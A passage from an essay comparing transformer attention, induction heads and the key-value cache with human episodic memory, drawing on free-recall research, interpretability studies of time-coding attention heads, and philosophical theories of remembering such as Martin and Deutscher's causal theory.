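A memory of a particular event has to be distinguishable from memories of similar events. *Beyond Semantics (2025)* tested this with five short "episodes" scattered among random tokens in one prompt. All five contained the same token. One might be B-A-H and another X-A-M, so A alone didn't identify the episode, and a model given B-A at the end of the prompt had to continue with H. When the cue came from the first episode, most of the models gave the right token the highest probability. Two state-space models, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, which don't keep a separate entry for each token, were less reliable, particularly for episodes near the end of the prompt.

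Keeping the entries separate evidently helps a model pick out one event from several. But the task involves very little of what people mean by an event, because a model could pass by learning that H follows the pair B-A, without any information about when the pair occurred. Psychologists have a better test of whether memory is organised by time.

### The contiguity effect

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then say as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that they studied close to it in time, which psychologists call the contiguity effect. They also go forward more often than backward. If someone has just said the tenth word on a list, the next is most likely to be the eleventh, followed in decreasing order of likelihood by the ninth, the twelfth and the eighth.

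Researchers summarise this with a curve that gives the probability of each lag, which is the distance in the list from one recalled word to the next. Going from the tenth word to the eleventh, for example, is a lag of +1. In people, the curve falls off gradually on both sides of zero and is a little higher for positive lags. *Time is of the essence* notes that with lists of only four to six items, people commonly start at the beginning and recall the items in order.

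The contiguity effect interests episodic memory researchers because nothing in the words themselves connects neighbours on a random list. If recalling "candle" leads a person to recall "boat", the link must come from the occasion when they studied the list.

### A context that drifts

The context maintenance and retrieval model, which Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana published in 2009, explains the effect by supposing that each word becomes linked to a slowly changing mental context. The context is a vector, $c$, and every new word shifts it a little:

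$$c_i=\rho\,c_{i-1}+\beta\,c_i^{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_i^{\text{in}}$ is what the $i$-th word contributes, $\beta$ sets how fast the context drifts, and $\rho$ shrinks the old context so that the vector keeps a length of 1. If each word contributes something new, $\rho=\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$. During study of the list, the model links each word in both directions with the context just before it.

Suppose the list is "lemon, drum, candle, boat, glove", each word contributes its own separate direction, and $\beta$ is 0.6, which makes $\rho$ 0.8. After "lemon", the context is 0.6 of "lemon" and 0.8 of the starting context. After "drum", it is 0.48 of "lemon", 0.6 of "drum" and 0.64 of the starting context, and the model links this mixture to "candle". Each new word multiplies the earlier weights by 0.8, so they shrink but never reach zero.

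Now the person recalls "candle". The model retrieves the context linked to it and blends this with the direction for "candle". It then compares the blend with the contexts linked to the other words. The table uses 80 percent retrieved context and 20 percent "candle", and leaves out any context left over from before the recall.

| Word | Lag | Match with the old context | Match with "candle" itself | Combined match |
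|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | −2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.51 |
| drum | −1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |
| boat | +1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| glove | +2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

"Boat" is the most likely to come next, then "drum", "glove" and "lemon", as in the human experiments. The old context produces the contiguity, because the context vector drifts slowly and so resembles its neighbours in both directions. "Candle" produces the forward preference, because it entered the context only after the person had seen it and so is part of only the later words' contexts. If $\beta$ were 1, the context would contain only the latest word, and the model would recall the rest of the list in order.

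*A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* uses the same idea to explain why people often begin with the last few words, whose contexts most resemble the context at the end of the list. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory* notes that the model's context includes the meanings of the words and the form in which a person encountered them, as well as time.

*Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* offers some support from brain recordings. Remembering an item brought back activity resembling that for its neighbours on the list, and the resemblance weakened with distance. But psychologists disagree about when the links between words form. In the model, a recalled word reinstates its old context, which then leads to the neighbours. Douglas Hintzman suggested instead, as *RECAPP-XPR* explains, that people may think back to earlier words while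 they study later ones. They would then link the words directly during study, and reinstated context would be unnecessary.

### How an induction head works

Language models have a mechanism that produces something like the contiguity effect. Given the random sequence "light cat table water light cat", a model should predict "table", because "table" followed "cat" the first time. The attention heads responsible, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict that token next.

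A single head in the first layer can't do this. Its key for "table" depends only on the word "table" and its position, so a query about "cat" has nothing in that key to match. Two heads in successive layers can do it together in two ways.

In K-composition, the model links "cat" to "table" when it first processes "table". A head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies "cat" into the residual stream at "table". The second layer then computes a key at "table" that encodes "came after cat". When "cat" occurs again, the induction head's query matches this key, and the head returns the value for "table".

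In Q-composition, most of the computation happens at the second "cat". A head in the first layer attends to the first "cat" and copies its position, 2, into the current residual stream. The induction head in the second layer uses that position to form a query for position 3, where it retrieves "table".

The difference between K-composition and Q-composition resembles the dispute about human recall. With K-composition, the model links neighbouring words as it reads them, much as Hintzman suggested people might. With Q-composition, it uses the repeated word to find that word's first appearance, then uses that appearance to find the neighbour. Both circuits would give the same answer, so there is reason to be cautious about inferring a memory mechanism from the order of recall.

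### Induction heads and the drifting context

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the context maintenance and retrieval model has the same two-step structure as Q-composition.

| Step | Induction head with Q-composition | Context maintenance and retrieval model |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The current token | The word just recalled |
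| First lookup | Returns the position of the token's earlier occurrence | Returns the context linked to the word |
| Second lookup | Returns the token at the next position | Returns the word whose linked context matches best |

Each lookup in the memory model is attention without the softmax, as in Kohonen's memory. The model's contexts correspond to position vectors, but each context depends on the one before it, whereas GPT-2's position vectors are fixed in advance. Ji-An and colleagues speculate that deeper transformers could build up a similar drifting context in the residual stream, but they did not test this.

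Ji-An and colleagues also measured attention heads in GPT-2 small. They gave the model a randomly ordered list of 100 common tokens twice in a row and recorded how strongly each head at a repeated token matched the tokens around its first occurrence. The induction heads' average scores were higher for nearby tokens than for distant ones and higher for later tokens than for earlier ones. The researchers then fitted the memory model's four parameters to each head's scores at lags from −5 to +5. Since four parameters can fit eleven points fairly well by accident, they also fitted a bell-shaped curve with four parameters for comparison. Across twelve models, the average error for the top induction heads was around 0.1 with the memory model and around 1 with the bell curve. The fitted drift rates were in a similar range to those for people.

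A good fit doesn't prove that a head works by induction. The memory model also fitted a head that attends mainly to the earlier copy of the current token and not to the token after that copy.

To test whether such heads matter for ordinary text, Ji-An and colleagues ablated (switched off) the 10 percent that best fitted the memory model. They measured how much better a language model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which indicates how well it uses earlier text. In most of the language models, this advantage shrank more than when they ablated the same number of random heads. They warn that ablation results are hard to interpret because other heads can compensate for the missing ones. The heads may also have been important for some reason other than their resemblance to human memory.

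### A sharper curve than the human one

A model's attention scores can differ from what it retrieves. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch and found heads whose scores fell gradually over about the three tokens after the repeated token, with no similar pattern before it. The models' outputs, however, mostly favoured the single next token.

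Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues extended the test to larger models in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (April 2026), using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contained 500 common words in random order and then repeated one from the middle. The researchers averaged the probability of each possible next word over 5,000 random orders, so that associations between particular words would cancel out.

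The curves for five of the eight models had a clear peak at a lag of +1 and were nearly flat elsewhere. The basic version of Mistral peaked at 0, meaning it tended to repeat the word again. Llama's curve was almost flat. None of the models showed the human pattern, in which the word before the repeated one also becomes more likely. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the sharp peak is probably specific to transformers and isn't simply a copy of human memory.

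A head can therefore have a human-like curve without producing human-like recall. Softmax may be part of the reason, since Ji-An and colleagues fitted the scores before softmax. Scores of 6, 4 and 3 for three neighbouring tokens decline gradually, but softmax turns them into weights of 84, 11 and 4 percent. Training probably contributes too. When a passage repeats in ordinary text, predicting the next word correctly requires a lag of exactly +1, and a model gains nothing from recalling the word before, whereas a person in a free recall experiment gets credit for either.

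The ablations support a special role for induction heads. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the probability of the next word was about 4.3 percent with only one head switched off. It fell to 1.4 percent without the top 100 induction heads and rose to 6.9 percent without 100 random heads from outside the top 300. In another test, models saw several solved examples and then had to repeat a list of 14 letters in order. Llama, whose curve had been nearly flat, now gave the correct next letter 98 percent of the time. This fell to 28 percent without 50 induction heads and to 90 percent without 50 random heads. Llama could therefore retrieve the order when the task required it, despite its earlier flat curve.

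All this is modest evidence for episodic recall. Induction heads use information about an event, namely which token followed which on a particular occasion, but they use it to continue a sequence. They don't provide information about how long ago the occasion was or which of two occasions came first.

### Which passage came first?

Pink, Vo and colleagues tested memory for order directly in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, which they presented in July 2026. They recruited people from the reading website Goodreads who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the previous 30 days. The final sample was 97 readers who answered at least three of four plot questions correctly. Each reader saw about ten pairs of 50-word passages from the novel and judged which had come first.

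The researchers gave the same task to two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Each prompt contained the entire novel, about 93,000 tokens, followed by a pair of passages and the question. The researchers removed chapter numbers and dates, and they presented every pair in both orders to control for any bias toward answering "A".

Readers scored close to chance when the passages were near each other in the book and did better as the distance increased. Both models also improved with distance, reaching at least 70 percent accuracy for passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the readers'. The larger model was more accurate than the readers for passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

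This distance effect is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any noisy estimate of position would produce it. Suppose a reader estimates where each passage falls in the book, with a typical error of 20,000 words. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, she will correctly order passages 2,000 words apart 53 percent of the time and passages 20,000 words apart 76 percent of the time. These percentages are the same whether she bases her estimates on a sense of time or on the plot.

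Pink and colleagues tested whether the models were inferring order from the plot, as readers can, since the discovery of a body has to come before the inquest. They cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. Accuracy barely changed and the distance effect remained, so the models must have had some other source of information about order. This result also answers the worry that the models had learned the novel during training, since they are unlikely to have encountered these shuffled versions.

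### The head that recovers the time

Pink and colleagues then looked for that source in the cached states. For each attention head, they averaged the cached values over each passage in the original text, and the head's output while the model processed that passage again in the question. If the head retrieves the time of a passage, both sets of vectors should reflect the order of the passages.

They searched for a time direction in a text of 60,000 random nouns, to avoid picking up the content of the novel. For each head, they took the direction in which its vectors varied most and tested whether the vectors' positions along it gave the right order for the shuffled novels and a transcript from the House of Commons. In each model, one head did far better than the rest. In the smaller model, this head was in layer 8 and gave 64 percent of its attention to the original occurrence of a passage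 when that passage reappeared. In the larger model, it was in layer 14 and gave 39 percent.

As the model reads the novel, the values this head stores seem to contain a component that changes steadily from the beginning of the text to the end. When a passage reappears in the question, the head seems to find the original and return its values, including the time component. It does the same for the other passage, which would let later parts of the network compare the two.

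The researchers tested this by changing the head's output $o$ along the time direction $w$, a vector of length 1, and only while the model processed the two passages in the question:

$$o'=o+(\alpha-1)(o\cdot w)\,w$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves the output unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the time component, and values above 1 amplify it. If $w$ is (1, 0) and the output is (0.6, 2), an $\alpha$ of 0 gives (0, 2) and an $\alpha$ of 1.75 gives (1.05, 2).

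Removing the component lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, which left both models near chance on average. In the smaller model, no other head had such an effect. Amplifying the component by a factor of 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9 points. In the larger model, removing the corresponding components from some other heads improved accuracy, so those heads had apparently been interfering.

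The Llama models represent position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on where each token is. The time code became stronger when the researchers turned this rotation off, so it is not a by-product of the rotation. A model with random weights had hardly any time code, so the model must learn it in training.

Mistral and Qwen models also show signs of the same mechanism, though there is less evidence for it. With texts of 8,000 tokens, switching off the most time-sensitive head reduced accuracy from 60 to 50 percent in a Mistral model and from 65 to 60 percent in a Qwen model. Pink and colleagues also asked the smaller Llama model to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order, and scored it from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect order). Without the time head, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 for a text of 500 words, and from 0.31 to 0.11 for one of 25,000 words.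 The head seems to matter most over long distances, while the model has other ways to order passages that are close together.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the episodic interpretation. The passage serves as a cue, the head retrieves the time when the model first processed it, and that time affects the answer. The drifting-context theory proposes a similar sequence for people. The head meets the "when" criterion in a way induction heads don't, because the model can compare two occasions instead of only continuing from one.

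### Is the store too good?

One objection to the comparison is that people forget most of what happens, while a transformer keeps everything. Pink and colleagues accept that attention has "effectively lossless access to past representations." In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored near the maximum on all ten tasks, which included retelling a short story and answering questions about the order of its events. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memories made little difference on most tasks. Scores became more human-like when the researchers removed the original text and let a model keep only four short notes, although it didn't always forget the same things as people.

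However, accuracy alone can't disqualify a memory. Someone who remembered every dinner of her life in perfect detail would have an extraordinary episodic memory. A lossless store also doesn't guarantee accurate recall. The Llama models had every token of the novel in their caches and still did little better than guessing about passages close together. Although the store is lossless, the retrieval is lossy in that the time head recovers one coarse number for each passage.

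Chauvet found a different kind of failure by adapting an experiment that Tulving and Michael Watkins published in 1975. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters received a list of 16 words in small batches, each word paired with an associated word or a rhyme. It then had to recall the listed words from new associates and rhymes. Of the words it had learned with an associate, it recalled 49 percent when the cue was another associate and 11 percent when the cue was a rhyme, compared with 52 and 45 percent for people. Many of the model's wrong answers were words strongly related to the cue that had never been on the list, so it was answering from general knowledge instead of recalling the list. But the model was small and struggled to produce rhymes even without a memory test, which could explain much of the gap.

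The more serious version of the objection is that a person who recalls a dinner has to rebuild it from fragments, whereas the model's cached values for the dinner scene in a novel are unchanged. A defender of the episodic reading can answer that the model also constructs its answer, because a head returns a weighted mixture of values that later layers have to interpret. This is true, but the model's materials are far more complete than anything the hippocampus is thought to index. The closer the stored states come to a full record of the text, the more the process resembles consulting the text again.

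### One context, and no reader

Another objection is that the cache covers only a single context. The readers in the study had finished the novel up to a month earlier and had had many other experiences since. The models answered with the novel still in their context, and nothing from that reading remained once the software discarded the cache. In this respect the cache is more like working memory.

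But working memory couldn't hold a novel, and how long a memory lasts doesn't determine what it is about. A person who forgets a dream by breakfast may still have remembered it on waking. The limit to one context is a bigger problem for the "when" of episodic memory. A reader can place the novel in her own life, after her holiday and before her sister's wedding, but the model's time code can place a passage only within the current text, because the code can't refer to anything before that text begins.

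The deepest objection is that a time code for a text isn't a memory of having read it. A scholar may know the order of a book's passages from studying its structure, which is knowledge about the book, and that order could differ from the order in which she read them if she skipped to the last chapter first. A transformer processes every text from beginning to end, so the two orders always coincide and no experiment of this type can separate them.

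The shuffled novels help a little, because the order of events in the story differs from the order in which the model processed the sentences, and the time code followed the processing order. The time code therefore records when the model processed something, not when it happened in the story. But it doesn't indicate that the model was the one that processed it, which is the essential part of episodic memory in Tulving's later sense. This matters less on the older, functional definition, under which the time head is a reasonable candidate for one component of episodic memory. "Where" remains untested, and it isn't obvious what would count as a place in a conversation. It could perhaps be a sentence's source document or its speaker.

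### Recalling a word and recalling the writing of it

In the earlier example, the model's one-word reply was "bread". To recall the word, a later token only has to read the cached entries at "bread". With something like the time head, the model could also establish that the word came after the sentence and before the question. It would then have the what and the when, but it would have the same information if an experimenter had typed the word instead of the model generating it.

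The cached entries at "bread" record only how the model read the word. Any trace of the model generating it must start in the upper layers at the previous token, where the prediction formed.

Recalling the event would therefore require the model to go from the word to the state just before it, a lag of −1. Bajaj and colleagues found no tendency in that direction in what models retrieve, but attention does allow it. In K-composition, a head copies information from the previous position as soon as the next token arrives. If a head in an upper layer copied the prediction this way, the entries at "bread" in the layers above would contain both the word and the prediction made just before it. A later token could then retrieve both. A match would be good evidence that the model had produced the word, and a mismatch would be good evidence that someone else had.

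Even so, a match wouldn't prove that the model produced the word, because an experimenter can insert the same word the model would have produced. A person who remembers saying "bread" may remember the intention, the movement of her mouth and the sound of her voice. A model can recover at most the intention, or something that plays a similar role, and the word that followed.

The experiments on induction heads and the time head don't show whether models recover even that much, because the researchers always supplied the text whose order or position they asked about. A comparable test for writing would need a question about a state that never appeared in the text, and a check that the answer depended on the entries cached at that moment rather than on reprocessing the sentence.

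## Re-perception of one's past

A woman finds a diary she kept at nineteen and reads about a ferry crossing she has completely forgotten. She learns that it rained, that her sister was seasick and that they missed their train. She still doesn't remember the crossing, and knows these facts only from the diary, as her daughter could if she read it.

Re-perception means taking in a past item afresh from a record of it, without relying on a retained result of the first encounter. If a woman reading her old diary suddenly recalls the smell of diesel, which the diary doesn't mention, she has started to remember, and the diary has merely prompted her.

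A language model has a record too, since the whole conversation exists as text. This suggests a short argument that attention only re-perceives:

1. Software can discard the cached states and rebuild them from the text without changing the model's behaviour.
2. Whatever is rebuilt from a record is perceived again, not remembered.
3. Therefore attention does not remember.

### What the software rebuilds, and from what

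The most direct evidence for the claim about rebuilding is the test in which Qasim and colleagues got identical tokens from six models with and without a cache. They generated 30 tokens with each model, always choosing the most probable one. Without a cache, the software had to process the entire text again at every step, which took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. The models were small and the outputs short, but the result follows from the architecture, so it should hold for larger models as well. (On large servers, rounding differences can occasionally tip a close choice between two words.)

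Qasim and colleagues also rebuilt the keys and values from residual vectors saved during the first pass. The rebuilt values were exact in every layer, and the keys were exact except in the layers of Gemma 3-4B that attend only to recent text. This experiment is less relevant than it looks, because a saved residual vector is itself left over from the first reading, so the result shows only that one retained state can replace another. They say that a single vector per token can serve every layer, but their equations compute each layer's keys and values from the vector entering that layer. A single vector would be enough only if the model recomputed everything from the first layer, where the vector is just the token's embedding and so contains nothing beyond the text.

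Rebuilding must also repeat the original computation exactly. When a simplified method ignored the Gemma model's restriction to recent text, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49 to 25 percent, which is close to guessing. The simplified method was at fault, because running the same model normally on the full text reproduced all 30 tokens.

Software can replace the cached states, but the model requires either the originals or their replacements. When Qasim and colleagues kept only the latest 32 tokens' entries in the smallest model and rebuilt nothing, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 26 to 135.

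With these qualifications, the claim about rebuilding is true. But the woman recovers only what she wrote in her diary, while a rebuilt cache also includes the model's original interpretation of every word and whatever the upper layers had encoded about the next word. To match the model, she would have to become nineteen again and repeat the crossing, with the same thoughts in the same order.

### The causal theory of memory

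In their 1966 paper *Remembering*, the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the classic explanation of why the woman isn't remembering. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) sets out their three conditions for remembering something. The person must now represent it with a certain accuracy. She must have observed it herself or, if it was something private such as an itch, have had it herself. Finally, her experience must have produced a state, or a series of states, that helps produce the present representation. This state is a memory trace, which carries the content of the experience forward.

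Martin and Deutscher used unusual cases to work out what kind of causal link the theory needs. In one, Kent has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident erases Kent's memory of the first, and Gray then tells him the story. Kent can describe the first accident again, but his experience of it led to this description only through Gray, so he has relearned what happened.

Requiring the whole causal chain to stay inside the body wouldn't solve the problem. Martin and Deutscher describe a student who can't remember a chemical formula, so he burns it into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. He remembers what he inscribed, not what he read in the book. They also imagine creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. While connected to the box, they remember as people do, without asking it questions, so a trace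 can evidently be outside the body.

A retained cache entry fits this theory well because the model produced it while processing an earlier token, and the entry still exists and supplies content to the present computation. If the software moves the cache to a disk and later reloads it, the disk is like the metal box.

A rebuilt entry doesn't fit. If a user wrote the words, the model's first reading of them contributed nothing to the rebuilt entry, because the text would have been the same without that reading. If the model wrote the words, its earlier processing helped produce the text, but the connection between that processing and the rebuilt entry runs through a record, as Kent's runs through Gray.

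| What the software does | Closest human case | Remembering on the causal theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cache | A person recalls an event | Yes |
| Saves the cache and reloads it | The creatures use their boxes | Yes |
| Rebuilds it from the model's own words | Kent hears his story from Gray | No |
| Rebuilds it from a user's words | A person rereads a forgotten article | No |

Martin and Deutscher would therefore agree that a rebuilt past isn't remembered, but this conclusion doesn't apply to a cache that was never discarded. On their view, a state can cause a result even if something else would have produced the same result without it. For example, someone who recalls a phone number has remembered it, even if she could have looked it up.

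An experimenter can test whether the model's next answer depends on the earlier text or on the stored vectors by changing one and leaving the other alone. Changing the vectors may change the answer, but changing the text on the screen can't, because the attention layers read only the vectors. The model therefore doesn't go back to the earlier text during ordinary generation. The argument for re-perception fails because it relies on an effect that the text could have but doesn't have in this case.

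### Remembering without knowing it

Martin and Deutscher's best-known example suggests that remembering doesn't require a sense of remembering, so the lack of one wouldn't show that a model can't remember. A painter paints a scene he believes he made up, but it exactly matches one he saw as a child. If that early experience left a trace that guided the painting, he remembers the scene without believing that he does.

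The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports Dorothea Debus's objection that people must be disposed to take their memories into account when they make judgments about the past. The painter isn't, so on her view he doesn't remember. The entry suggests a compromise in which the painter remembers, but not episodically, because he isn't aware of having lived through the event. A model that answers a question about an earlier message would meet Debus's condition in a minimal sense. When it uses the same cached states only to choose the next word of a story, it is more like the painter.

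The trace must also contribute its content. In *Beyond the causal theory?*, Michaelian and Robins discuss Roger, whom a hypnotist makes highly suggestible during a magic show. Later, still suggestible, he accepts a friend's account of the show. His suggestibility helps explain why he believes the account, but its content came from his friend. Some attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of a text. If they use that entry only to reduce the weight on the others, the entry affects the output without contributing its content, much as the show affected Roger's belief, and the model isn't remembering the first token.

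Critics of the causal theory point out that several experiences can shape a single trace, as Langland-Hassan explains in *Propping up the Causal Theory*. If traces blend in this way, a causal link can't settle which event a person remembers. The same problem can arise in the cache. Although it stores a separate entry for each token, an upper-layer entry already contains information from earlier tokens, and a head then mixes several values together. Suppose a user has described two similar dinners and the model's answer draws on both. Each description contributed causally to the answer, so the causal connection alone can't determine which dinner the model has recalled.

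### Does memory need a trace of the event?

Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering requires a causal link to the remembered event. On his simulation theory, to remember is to imagine an event from one's past through a reliable process. People construct scenes of the past much as they construct scenes of the future, and future events can't have left any traces. *Is De Brigard a simulationist?* makes clear that Michaelian doesn't reject traces altogether. Remembering still draws on stored information, but none of it has to come from the remembered event.

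On this theory, Kent may remember the accident if he later imagines it accurately and the process he uses is reliable. Under the same conditions, the woman with the diary could be remembering when she pictures the wet deck after reading that it rained, although the reading itself is not remembering. If Michaelian is right, then, the claim that nobody can remember what they have rebuilt from a record is false.

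Rebuilding a transformer's cache is an extremely reliable process, so it wouldn't by itself disqualify the model. It is less clear that the model imagines a past event. A head that retrieves the subject of a sentence to choose a verb isn't representing anything as having happened. A model that describes how a conversation began is a better candidate.

Michaelian and Robins also describe two theories that lie between these positions. Jordi Fernández's functionalist theory classifies a mental state by its typical role. Memories are typically caused by past experience and lead to beliefs about it, but a particular memory needn't have that cause. On this view, a rebuilt cache might count as memory in a system that normally keeps its cache, because states of that type usually come from the earlier processing.

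Denis Perrin agrees that remembering requires a causal link to the past experience, but denies that the link transmits content. In his procedural theory, constructing a scene in perception makes it easier to construct again later. A rebuilt cache doesn't meet this condition, because the weights don't change during a conversation and rebuilding the cache takes as much computation as building it the first time.

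These theories differ on rebuilt states, but none of them implies that a model with a retained cache fails to remember just because it could have rebuilt that cache.

### The same contents with a different history

Suppose a company deletes a conversation's cache on Monday night and rebuilds it with the same contents on Tuesday morning. The model would give the same answers on both days, but according to the causal theory, it remembered the conversation on Monday and had to relearn it on Tuesday.

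Michaelian and Robins accept the equivalent for people, though it may seem absurd. They write that remembering and relearning can produce exactly the same representation, and that only its history then distinguishes them. Martin and Deutscher likewise imagine a person who forgets an event and later has a "memory" implanted that matches it by coincidence. That person has no memory of the event, however convincing the implant seems.

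Qasim and colleagues did something similar to a model. They ran it on the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and copied the residual vectors into a run on "What language is spoken in France?" The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they used. A transformer's next step depends on its present states, not on how they came about, so the model cannot distinguish a rebuilt cache from the original.

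The history still matters for reliability. If Gray gets a detail of the accident wrong, Kent will repeat the mistake, so his agreement is no evidence that Gray was right. If someone edits the conversation log on Monday night, the rebuilt cache will reflect the edited text, while a retained cache would still reflect the original. Retained and rebuilt states with the same contents differ in where they came from and which errors they are exposed to, but not in what the model can do with them. They are therefore different in kind under a theory that defines memory by its history, but not under one that defines it by present abilities.

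### The frozen reading

Very little is new each time attention reads the stored vectors in the cache. This is a problem for a defender of re-perception who gives up the argument about rebuilding and says instead that the cache itself is the record, and that attention perceives the earlier text afresh with each reading.

A person reading "They met at the bank, by the third willow along the river" for the first time may picture a building with cash machines. If she reads it again, she pictures a riverbank from the start, because she knows how the sentence ends. The transformer's cached states at "bank" do not change when the model later reads "river".

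Suppose a head's values have two entries, the first for money and the second for rivers, and that the value at "bank" is (6, 4), which leans toward money, while the value at "river" is (0, 8). The user then asks where the couple met, and the head's attention weights depend on the exact wording of the question.

| Weight on "bank" | Weight on "river" | Contribution of "bank" | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
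| 0.75 | 0.25 | (4.5, 3) | (4.5, 5) |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | (3, 2) | (3, 6) |

Both outputs favor the river, so the model can answer correctly, but the contribution of "bank" still favors money by three to two. The new query can change how much of the old value the head uses, and other heads may have stored different information about the word. But no query can give "bank" the value it would have had if "river" had come first.

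Only the states at "river" and later tokens can contain the correct interpretation. A person would have a similar record if she wrote "money?" beside "bank" and then "no, a riverbank" at the end of the line, without erasing the first note.

Rebuilding the cache doesn't improve the model's interpretation of "bank" either. The mask still prevents "bank" from attending to "river", so the model processes "bank" without the ending, as it did the first time. A person rereading the sentence already knows how it ends, so rebuilding the cache is more like repeating the first reading than like rereading.

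The model can reread the sentence only if the sentence appears in the text a second time. When the model reaches the second "bank", the first copy's "river" is already in the cache, so the new entries at "bank" can reflect the right meaning. The model re-perceives its past when a user pastes in an earlier message or when it quotes its own earlier answer. The original entries remain available, so the model can remember the first reading during the second.

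Ordinary attention is more like using notes made during the first reading. Whether that counts as remembering depends on how a person uses the notes. Sutton and Windhorst discuss the philosopher Andy Clark's example of Otto, who has early Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. If Otto has to look something up and then work out what the entry means, he is consulting a record. If he uses the notebook automatically, Clark argues, it can be a medium of remembering, like the creatures' metal boxes. An attention head adds what it retrieves directly to the residual stream, without a separate step for identifying a record and drawing conclusions from it. Later layers interpret the result, but a brain also has to interpret what its traces supply.

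The frozen reading is a poor match for human memory too, because people's memories change with what they learn later. Sutton and Windhorst describe someone who sees a crash in bad light and remembers one of the cars as blue. After hearing that it was green, she may come to remember a green car. The new memory is more accurate, although she got the colour from somebody else. A transformer would keep the entry for the blue car and add another for the correction. So the example of the bank is strong evidence against re-perception but doesn't show that attention works like human memory.

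### The model's own words and other people's

A transformer computes the same cached states for a word whether the model or a user wrote it. This seems to favour the view that the model re-perceives its past, since it receives even its own words as input, like a person who learns what she said by listening to a recording.

But the comparison concerns how the words enter the cache, not how later tokens access them. A person hears her own voice and other people's voices with the same ears, and can later remember both. Martin and Deutscher's conditions for remembering something public, such as a spoken sentence, require her to have observed it but not to have produced it.

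Private events are different, because they must have been her own. The nearest equivalent in a model is the prediction that forms just before a word. The model also forms a prediction before every word of a user's message, although no program uses it to pick a token, so a trace of a prediction isn't enough to identify the model's own words. At a later token, the model would also need to check whether the prediction agreed with the word that followed. Experiments with inserted replies test whether models use this kind of information.

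### Attention turned inward

The name "attention" may make re-perception seem more plausible than it is, because attending sounds like looking or listening. Marvin Chun, Julie Golomb and Nicholas Turk-Browne proposed a broader definition in *A Taxonomy of External and Internal Attention* (2011). External attention selects among what the senses are currently providing, such as one voice in a crowded room. Internal attention selects among what the mind already contains, including items in working memory, long-term memories and task rules. A person who has left the room and goes over what each guest said is both remembering and using internal attention.

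On this definition, a system can attend and remember in the same act. The transformer's attention to earlier tokens is mostly internal, since the keys and values are states the model has already computed. Only the current token arrives from outside, and by the second layer it too is an internal state. "Internal attention" describes the selection step better than "re-perception" does, but the term doesn't specify which kind of memory the selected items belong to, because Chun and colleagues apply it to several kinds.

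Transformer attention also resembles human attention less than the shared name suggests. People can keep an item in mind by attending to it, and may lose it when their attention shifts. A transformer's cached states persist whether or not any head attends to them, so its attention selects items but does not maintain them.

### The just-past

Primary memory, as William James described it, comes even closer to perception. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he distinguished it from recollection because its object has never left consciousness and so doesn't have to be brought back. At the end of a short sentence, for example, a listener doesn't have to recall the opening words, because they are still part of what she is hearing.

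Edmund Husserl developed a similar idea, which he called retention, in lectures on the consciousness of time in 1905. His standard example was a melody. To hear one, a listener must still be aware of the earlier notes, but as just past. If each note vanished completely when the next one sounded, she would hear only isolated notes, and if the notes stayed unchanged, she would hear them all at once. Retention is part of hearing the present note, rather than a second hearing of the earlier ones or an act of recall.

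Attention over the last few words of a sentence resembles this quite closely. Earlier values enter the computation in every layer and help shape the current word's meaning, so the model doesn't first process the current word alone and then look back. It also doesn't have to bring the earlier entries back after an absence, because the heads may have been reading them at every token since the model computed them.

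Husserl's retained notes change as they recede, however, and each new moment retains the previous moment together with everything that it retained. Cached states don't sink into the past like this. In models that use rotation to represent position, the distance between two tokens does affect how well they match. If $R_t$ is the rotation at position $t$, the dot product of a query $q$ there with a key $k$ from position $j$ is

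$$(R_t q)\cdot(R_j k)=q\cdot R_{j-t}\,k$$

so only the distance between the positions matters. Take a pair of entries that turns by 0.1 radians per token, with both $q$ and $k$ equal to (1, 0). Their match is 0.995 at a distance of one token, 0.54 at ten and −0.99 at thirty, but it is back to almost 1 at sixty-three. Other pairs turn at other speeds, and a head can combine them to favour recent tokens. The match therefore changes with distance while the stored content stays the same, and nothing requires it to fade steadily.

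Primary memory also covers only a few seconds, while a cache can hold a whole novel. Suppose the first chapter mentions a locked drawer, and the heads give its entries almost no weight for the next 90,000 tokens. When a character takes out the drawer's key, one head puts most of its weight on those entries. In James's terms, this looks more like recollection than primary memory, if going unused can stand in for being absent from consciousness. But the same softmax operation retrieves both the drawer and the previous word, and no particular distance separates the two kinds of memory.

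## Thoughts a model holds without writing them down

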